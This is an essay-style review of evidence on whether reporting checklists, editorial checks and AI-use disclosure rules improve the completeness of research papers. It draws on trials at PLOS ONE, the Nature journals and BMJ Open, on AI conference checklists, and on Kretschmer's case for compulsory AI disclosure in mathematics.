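Much of the gap in the top row probably comes from the wording of the items. TRIPOD+AI also requires authors to explain why they chose the data and how representative the data are, so its item is harder to satisfy. The review counted an item as reported only if the paper supplied every part of it, so a score of 28% does not mean that 72% of the information was missing. Even so, both groups reported poorly, and a reader usually could not have applied one of these models to a patient from the paper alone.

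Partheniadis and colleagues cite somewhat higher scores from other fields, with a median of 41% for machine-learning models in cancer and 46% for prediction models in obstetrics. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, Salama, Godinich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 studies of cancer patients and also found that most had important limitations, including a lack of transparent reporting.

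Reporting is often poor in studies without AI too. *Poor reporting quality of randomized controlled trials comparing treatments of COVID-19* scored 127 drug and treatment trials on CONSORT, the standard checklist for randomised trials, and found an average score of 52%, with a range of 9% to 86%. Collins (2025), in *The importance of transparency in predictive AI*, describes a review of 228 articles on prognostic models for chronic lung disease, mostly from before machine learning became common. Of those articles, 64% did not describe how the authors handled missing data, 70% did not give the full model, and 78% did not assess calibration. Collins, who helped write TRIPOD+AI, lists much the same gaps in machine learning studies, along with small samples and missing details about model tuning.

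### Asking authors for a checklist

A low score shows only that authors did not follow a checklist. To find out whether asking authors for a checklist helps, researchers have to compare papers whose authors were asked with similar papers whose authors were not. Hair, Macleod and Sena (2019) did this at the journal *PLOS ONE* with ARRIVE, a checklist for animal research. They report the trial, known as IICARus, in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*.

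Between March and June 2015, the researchers randomly divided 1,689 submitted manuscripts into two groups. The journal required authors in one group to send a completed ARRIVE checklist, with page numbers, before their paper could go forward. Papers in the other group went through the usual process. Neither the authors nor the peer reviewers knew about the trial. Trained assessors, who did not know which group a paper belonged to, then scored the 672 accepted papers.

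No paper in either group met all 38 subitems. Even a paper with a 95% chance of meeting each subitem would meet all 38 only 14% of the time (0.95³⁸), if the chances were independent. But the median paper also fell far short, meeting 39.5% of the relevant subitems with the checklist and 36.8% without it.

Only one subitem clearly improved. The share of papers that described how the animals lived, including their food, lighting and cage temperature, rose from 52% to 74%. Authors can easily add such details to a finished manuscript. In an exploratory comparison, 42% of authors in the checklist group reported whether they had assigned animals to treatments at random, compared with 29% in the other group, but only 19% in both groups reported whether assessors were blinded.

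The request also cost time. The median paper took 13 days to reach an academic editor, compared with 9 in the other group.

The journal had called the checklist compulsory, but papers went ahead even if authors ignored two requests, and nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. The trial therefore shows that an unchecked form has very little effect, but it did not test what would happen if an editor read the form.

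Weaker measures have done no better. After the *Journal of Neurophysiology* updated its instructions to authors, *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* examined 580 of its papers and found that several poor practices had persisted or worsened. About 40% of the papers did not define a threshold for statistical significance.

Some researchers suspected that authors receive checklists too late, after they have written the paper. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, gave authors a writing template with the checklist items under the relevant headings. Manuscripts from authors given the template fully reported 57% of items, compared with 50% for authors given only general advice. The difference could easily be due to chance, because only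 37 of the 130 participants sent in a manuscript. An earlier trial at 46 journals, which gave authors a customised web checklist after submission, also found no benefit.

### Ticking the box and supplying the detail

A completed checklist can be wrong. Blanco, Biggane and Cobo (2018) picked 12 randomised trials at random from three journals that publish authors' CONSORT checklists. Six trials needed a specialised version of the checklist, but their authors hadn't used it. Of the other six, only one paper contained everything its checklist claimed on the six items examined.

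In one of the mismatches, the authors ticked the checklist item on how they kept treatment assignments hidden until the right moment. Their paper said that someone had picked a card "blindly" for each participant. A reader cannot tell from this whether anyone could have looked at the card first or picked another one.

The same problem appears in animal research. In *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, 18 of 250 publications from 2018 stated that they complied with the ARRIVE reporting guidelines, but none came close to full compliance. Some authors who attached a checklist marked the animals' health and welfare as "not relevant".

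AI researchers could do this just as easily. Each sentence in the table's middle column would let an author tick the box, but only the sentence to its right gives readers the information. The examples are invented.

| Item | Enough to tick the box | The detail |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | "We handled missing values by standard methods." | "Living situation was missing for 11% of admissions; we added a 'not recorded' category." |
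| Leakage | "We tested the model on held-out data." | "We kept all of a patient's admissions on the same side of the split." |
| Human validation | "Experts validated the labels." | "Two people who could not see the model's labels coded 500 random answers." |

### The Nature checklist

The best results for a checklist come from the Nature journals. From May 2013, authors of life-science papers had to complete one while revising their manuscripts. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared papers submitted before and after that date and matched them with papers on similar topics from other publishers. The researchers removed dates and journal names from the files as far as they could, and two trained assessors read each paper.

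The main question was whether papers on animal experiments addressed randomisation, blinding, the choice of sample size, and animals left out of the analysis. In the Nature journals, the share that addressed all four rose from 0 of 203 papers before the change to 31 of 189 (16%) after it. In the other journals, it was 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 after.

Authors could satisfy three of the four items by saying they had not taken the precaution. The table therefore distinguishes papers that reported taking it from those that only mentioned it.

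| Precaution | Reported taking it, before → after | Mentioned it at all, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation (with the method) | 2% → 11% | 10% → 68% |
| Blinding | 4% → 23% | 6% → 63% |
| Sample size calculation | 2% → 15% | 4% → 64% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from sentences such as "we did not randomise the animals". These sentences help readers judge the result without guessing, but they also show that a reporting rule can succeed without changing many experiments. The same would probably be true of AI studies. A rule might lead many more authors to write "we did not test the model at another hospital" without leading many more to test it there.

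The study was not randomised, so other changes at the Nature journals may have contributed. Editors and reviewers were probably paying more attention to reporting in general at the time. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compared *Nature* with *Cell* and also linked the checklist to better reporting, though not of the animals' sex. The checklist did not visibly improve code sharing, which matters more for AI. Before the change, 3 of 14 relevant papers came with their code, compared with 5 of 24 after it.

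The Nature journals did better than *PLOS ONE* most likely because their editors were heavily involved. Authors also had a strong incentive to comply, since they were already revising a paper that a prestigious journal might accept.

### Checklists at AI conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, several of which have their own checklists. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy encouraging authors to release code. Joelle Pineau and colleagues later reported that nearly 75% of that year's accepted papers linked to code, up from less than half the year before. It is unclear how much the checklist contributed, because the code policy began at the same time and code sharing was already becoming more common.

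Language-technology conferences adopted a similar checklist in 2020. In 2023 Ian Magnusson, Noah Smith and Jesse Dodge analysed 10,405 completed copies and found signs that authors were reporting more about their training settings and how much computing they used. But authors filled in the checklists themselves and had a reason to tick "yes", because papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. Authors promised to release their code for only 46% of submissions. Despite the checklists, exact model names are still not routine in this field. Dong and colleagues found a snapshot in only 14% of mentions of closed models.

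### When somebody checks

If forms that nobody checks fail, journals can have someone check them. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of this at *BMJ Open*, which already required a CONSORT checklist. For 12 randomly chosen manuscripts, a researcher who knew CONSORT well checked eight important items in each and wrote to the authors about each gap. In a typical request, the researcher asked for the exact method used to generate the random sequence and included an example. Another 12 manuscripts went through ordinary peer review.

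After revision, the checked papers reported 7.0 of the 8 items adequately, and the others reported 5.7. After adjustment for how complete the papers were at the start, the difference was 1.4 items (95% interval 0.3 to 2.6). The trial was small, and the researchers had to estimate scores for six papers that the journal rejected before revision. Still, the result fits the pattern at the Nature journals. A specific request works better than a form, probably because an author who is asked "which method did you use?" has to answer or openly refuse.

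Each check took 87 minutes on average. *PLOS ONE* published about 5,000 papers on animal research a year when the IICARus trial began. Checking them all at that speed would take about 7,250 hours a year, or the work of four full-time employees. A large publisher could afford that, but a small journal run by volunteers might not be able to.

Software could do some of this work. According to the study of the Nature journals, simple text searches can detect some precautions with a sensitivity and specificity above 80%. Suppose a tool with exactly 80% for both reads 1,000 papers, of which 200 report a certain detail. It detects the detail in 160 of those 200, but also wrongly marks it as present in 160 papers that lack it, so half of its positive results are wrong. Its negative results are much more reliable, since 640 of the 680 papers it marks as lacking the detail, or 94%, do lack it. A journal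 could therefore use such a tool to ask authors about apparent gaps, but should not use it to certify that a paper is complete.

Language models can evaluate the meaning of a text instead of searching it for fixed phrases. At NeurIPS 2024, Alexander Goldberg and colleagues offered authors a model that compared their checklist answers with their paper. Authors submitted 234 papers to it, and over 70% of those who answered a survey found it useful. Some complained that it was inaccurate or too strict. The researchers also showed that authors could raise their scores by inventing justifications, so a person still has to check the answers that matter most.

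### What authors say stops them

*Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports on an Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers. Most supported disclosure, but 74% were unsure what AI use they should disclose, and 44% worried that disclosure would make others think less of their work. Only 36% kept records of their AI use during research. One respondent said, "I tend to make sure my AI use is undetectable".

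These figures mostly concern help with reading and writing. The most common uses of AI tools were finding existing research (55%), summarising it (46%) and editing the write-up (45%). An author may reasonably wonder whether to disclose that an AI tool corrected a sentence. The researchers in case B have no such doubt, because a model that produced all 15,000 labels is part of the method, and leaving it out would mislead readers. The 74% figure is therefore not the share of researchers who don't know that they must report a model like the one in case B.

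The figure on records matters whether authors use AI to help with writing or as part of their method. Missing notes do more harm when the AI is part of the method, because authors will find it harder to reconstruct which model snapshot they used than how a chatbot helped with the introduction.

Fear of stigma also affects the disclosure of writing help more than the disclosure of research methods. Readers may think less of an author who let a chatbot draft the discussion, but few would think less of one who named the software used for a measurement. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* argues that a blanket "we used AI" worsens the stigma, because readers may assume that the AI supplied the ideas. It recommends a plain acknowledgement of ordinary help, and a more specific sentence only if the AI made a real intellectual contribution. This seems sensible, and it would also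 answer part of the question that confused the 74%.

### The case for compulsory disclosure in mathematics

Mathematicians have less experience with reporting rules because they rarely collect data and readers can in principle check a proof no matter who wrote it. In June 2026, the Leiden Declaration, described by Leiden University (2026), asked them to disclose the AI tools, prompts and methods they use. Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences urgently need to require detailed disclosure.

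Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, helped select papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. The conference received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers Kretschmer handled, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. Half of these were obviously bad, but the others took effort to detect. Experts gave one paper positive scores after reading its polished opening pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. Another submission's authors admitted they had never read it and were testing whether AI-written papers could get past human referees.

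SODA already had a disclosure rule, but Kretschmer considers it so vague that it was "effectively useless", because authors who broke it were rarely punished and few of the honest ones gave enough detail to help. Kretschmer concludes that conferences need a more exact rule and that researchers should treat disclosure as part of the work. The essay opens with an example disclosure that names GPT-5.6 Sol, lists the tasks it did, such as checking facts and helping with the bibliography, and states that a human wrote all the text.

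An exact rule would help honest authors, who would know what to write, and referees, who could read an AI-generated proof with particular care. It would do little against people who submit papers they haven't read, since they can also submit a false disclosure. Kretschmer accepts that disclosure won't solve every problem. An exact rule may be useful against dishonest authors mainly because a conference can penalise a false answer to a precise question more easily than a vague answer to a vague question.

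The Scholarly Kitchen proposes that publishers instead ask whether the data are reliable, whether others can reproduce the results and who is responsible for them. The two positions are compatible when AI is used as a research method, because nobody can try to reproduce case B without the model's name and the prompt. They conflict mainly over AI used for writing help, since detailed disclosure there adds work and seldom helps anyone test the result.

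### Lists that age, and plans made in advance

Checklists for AI also go out of date quickly. TRIPOD lasted nine years before TRIPOD+AI replaced it, but a separate version for language models followed within a year. Checklist developers can publish numbered versions, and authors can state which one they used, as they do for software. But with more versions, authors may miss the one they need. None of the six trials that needed a specialised CONSORT checklist came with one, although the right versions had appeared between 2008 and 2012 and the authors submitted their papers after May 2015. A short permanent core, with a few items that change often, would be easier to follow than a new list for every technology.

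A checklist completed at the end of a study cannot reveal results that the authors left out. Collins cites an analysis of 306,888 AUC values from medical abstracts. There were too many just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below. This suggests that some researchers kept adjusting their models or choosing among results until the AUC passed a round number, and each of their papers could still have met every item on a checklist.

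*Registration* makes this harder. Researchers deposit a dated plan in a public register before they see the results, so readers can later compare the plan with the paper. The researchers in case B could register their two models, the five wordings of the prompt and the comparison between age groups. Readers could then notice if the paper left out the two repeats in which the age difference was not significant. Few researchers register their studies of prediction models. In the COVID-19 review, only 3 of the 22 machine-learning studies met the item on registration, and none met the item on giving access to a protocol.

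Researchers can still change a registered plan, but readers can see what changed. The researchers who studied the Nature checklist first planned to call it a success only if 80% of papers addressed all four precautions. Before looking at the data, they decided to test for any change instead, and they reported the switch. Readers can therefore see that the rise from 0% to 16%, a clear improvement by the new standard, fell short of the original target.
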